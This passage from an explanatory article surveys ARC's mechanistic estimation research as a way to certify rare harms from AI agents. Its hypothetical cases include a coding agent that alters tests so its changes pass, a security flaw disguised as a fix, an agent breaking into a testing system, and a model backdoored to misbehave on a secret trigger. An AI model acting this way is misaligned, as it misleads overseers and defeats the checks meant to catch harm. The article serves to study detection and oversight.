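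The saving in samples depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million samples would probably not reveal a weaker dependence between such rare conditions, so the evidence for independence has to come from the mechanism.

ARC expects the relevant structure in a real network to be too complicated for people to understand, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation. The explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights.

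### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average output of a computation, such as an agent followed by a checker that outputs 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by N. Under the *matching sampling principle*, every network architecture has an estimator that meets the following conditions, where ε² stands for 1/N.

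- *Running time:* it takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs.
- *Error:* its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single run.
- *Method:* it is mechanistic.

The estimator also receives an explanation of the particular network, with a length at most proportional to the number of weights. In ARC's first attempt at the principle, the explanation could contain the answer. The final version therefore requires a single explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, and it limits the squared error averaged over those questions.

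ARC illustrates why this might be true with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs and so tend to agree, which the explanation can include. Another is that only 10 of the bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then specify the 10 bits, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations.

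An estimator that only matched sampling would not help the firm. If the true risk were 0.1 per cent, the estimator's typical error, given the time of 10,000 runs, could be 0.03 percentage points, the same as testing. But ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

The principle remains unproved, and a stronger version is false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe ARC's earlier conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do so for several problems, including the fraction of solutions to random logical formulas. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, with a proof. The counterexample does not affect the original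 principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling.

Even if the principle were proved, its estimates would not certify an agent's behaviour. The principle limits only the average error over random questions, so the estimator could still be badly wrong about a few of them. The firm wants to know about one agent and one kind of harm, and it chose that question because the answer might be bad, so its question may be one of those few.

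### Random networks

The clearest success so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed function to each. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a bell curve.

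Their method tracks the distribution of the numbers in each layer, without running any inputs through the network.

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, described by its *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer.
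3. Calculate approximately how the ReLU changes these cumulants.
4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the average output.

If the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A formula gives this immediately, while sampling would take about 340,000 draws to reach a typical error of 0.001.

Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions in place of the ReLU, their best method can reach a small enough target error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width (the number of neurons per layer). They also tested it on ReLU networks of width 256. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's on networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower on networks with 4. On networks with 8, the most detailed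 version of the method did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output the probability of exceeding a high threshold, and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs. For probabilities near one in 570,000, the typical error was less than 30 per cent of the true value. The method still beat the alternatives for probabilities close to one in 57 million. By the rule of three, 5,695 test runs without the event would support an upper limit of only about one in 1,900 on its probability.

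These results depend on random weights, but training gives weights structure, so the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the whole programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step is to update the analysis as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

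### Errors that grow with depth

Depth matters for larger budgets because each layer works on the previous layer's output, much as each step of an agent works on the results of earlier steps. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest cumulant order they track. With K = 3, a network of the same width but 50 times as deep could have 125,000 times the squared error.

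The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) announced an open contest to test how well other people could handle deep networks. Entrants had to estimate a random MLP's average output as accurately as possible within a fixed amount of computation. The organisers allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible ones to be mechanistic.

In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, and sampling did better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes a mechanistic entry that greatly improved on Wu and colleagues' approach. On 30 networks, its squared error was still about eight times that of a method that ran carefully spaced inputs through the network.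 The entry's squared error grew roughly as depth to the power 2.2, so doubling the depth would multiply it by 4.6. For a version of the original method that tracked fourth-order cumulants, the power was 4.1, so doubling the depth would multiply the error by about 17.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to make mechanistic methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, another contestant, 504aldo, built on Wu and colleagues' method and measured a score about 200 times better than pure sampling's. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. Some of the method's constants came from fitting it to eight of the public networks, so part of its accuracy may be specific to networks of that shape.

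Mechanistic estimates can far outperform sampling on wide, fairly shallow random networks but do worse than sampling on deeper, narrower ones. A run of 50 million tokens is a much longer chain of calculations than 32 layers.

### Rare outputs of small trained transformers

ARC's earlier experiments used trained networks, with weaker results. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. The inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens, and a "catastrophe" occurred when the model rated a particular word, such as "tree", the most likely next token. Hilton and his colleague Gabe Wu chose words for which this happened with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

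The paper's best method based on the model's internals takes the numbers in the last hidden layer for each sampled input, splits them into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand samples would give a million combinations, but a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, so it can count a dangerous combination that never occurred in a sample.

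This method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which was applied here to the inputs instead of the model. Hilton calls importance sampling a black-box method, although his team's version used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. The method based on internals used only the last hidden layer, and Hilton hopes future methods will make much more use of earlier layers. The experiments therefore give little evidence about what a fuller analysis could achieve, and they covered only the choice of a single token.

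### Inputs that nobody can describe

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that such estimates can give real probabilities for deployed systems. In Matolcsi (2025), *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that causes a catastrophe when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts, multiplying the three rates gives a probability of about one in 100 billion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and even perfect knowledge of the model would not reveal this connection, because it exists in the world and not in the model's weights.

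According to Matolcsi, ARC's reply is that an estimate only needs to be as good as the knowledge implicit in the model. The analysis should find such a connection, but only if the model's weights contain information about it. He considers this reasonable, but writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what some versions of it meant. The reply is not enough for the firm, because a certificate has to give the actual rate of harm even if the model doesn't contain enough information to predict it.

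ARC's researchers now treat the model and its data differently. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that only observation can show how often people ask for homework help. It argues that sampling is acceptable there because nobody has optimised the world to look safe, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to its developers. An analyst could fit a distribution to observed inputs and then calculate mechanistically what the model does with them. This approach seems sensible, but the fitted distribution still has to describe rare combinations correctly.

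Matolcsi also discusses a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any input distribution an evaluator could write down would give the factors a negligible probability, so even an accurate estimate of risk would be close to zero. Hilton suggests that an evaluator might describe such inputs without being able to produce one, for example as "all inputs that a certain code turns into a long string of zeros". The evaluator would still have to think of the right description, which is easy for a token cap but not for a secret trigger.

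### Hidden structure and anomaly detection

Having a network's weights does not guarantee that anyone can understand them. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights in this way, analysing them would be no better than testing the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to handle such cases by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. One version of the matching sampling principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation this way in at most a constant multiple of the training time. But ARC's researchers do not yet have a single non-trivial example of extracting and using structure that they fully understand. The plan also requires access to training, so a firm that buys a finished model would depend on the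 developer to supply the explanation.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* instead aims to identify when a particular output looks good for the wrong reason. For example, the coding agent's changes may normally pass the tests because they fix the bug. If one change passes because the agent altered the test, a different mechanism has produced the same good result. A detector that picked up this difference could flag the run even if the reviewers saw nothing wrong. It might also flag a security flaw that looks like an ordinary fix.

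*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that its author cannot explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. The firm therefore cannot count on anomaly detection to catch what its reviewers miss.

### A longer run as a larger computation

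A mechanistic estimate, like a test result, is for a specified computation and input distribution. In one version of the matching sampling principle, the computation can be any computer program that stops within a million steps. Changing the limit to 50 million steps defines a different computation, with its own average output. If the agent needs 8 million tokens to break into the testing system, a perfect mechanistic estimate of the break-in risk under a cap of 1 million tokens would be zero.

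Unlike testing, this approach could in principle let the firm estimate the model's behaviour over 50 million tokens without having a single run of that length. The analysis would have to cover the whole loop in which the model writes text, the tools respond, a summary replaces the earlier text, and the model continues. The principle allows an estimator time in proportion to the length of one run, so raising the cap 50-fold could also make the estimate take 50 times as long.

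A further difficulty is that an agent applies the same network at every step, whereas each layer of a random MLP has its own independent weights. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks, which also reuse their weights, to be much harder to analyse than random MLPs, because complex structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. In 2025 it listed analysing them as an unsolved problem whose solution might lead to major progress on the general case.

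Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words and end with a threat to kill the user when the prompt is ten random words from a dictionary. He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely paths lead to that ending. If the model can also search the web while it writes, the estimate has to include what it might find there.

The coding agent has the same problem on a larger scale, since its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Old bug reports describe how a run begins, but not the state of the program after 4,000 steps of changes or how an outside website would respond to a request the agent never made in testing. The firm could reduce this problem by running the agent on a sealed copy of the program with no network access. The compiler, tests and files would then all be software, so an analyst could in principle treat them as part of the computation.

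An analysis of single steps could cover every budget if it worked like the proof about the archive. The analyst would describe a set of states and show that, from any of them, the probability that one step does harm or leaves the set is at most η. The probability of harm within T steps would then be at most Tη, for any T. One sentence was enough to describe the set for the file-clearing program, but the agent's description would have to cover everything its summaries might contain after any number of rewrites and everything its tools might return.
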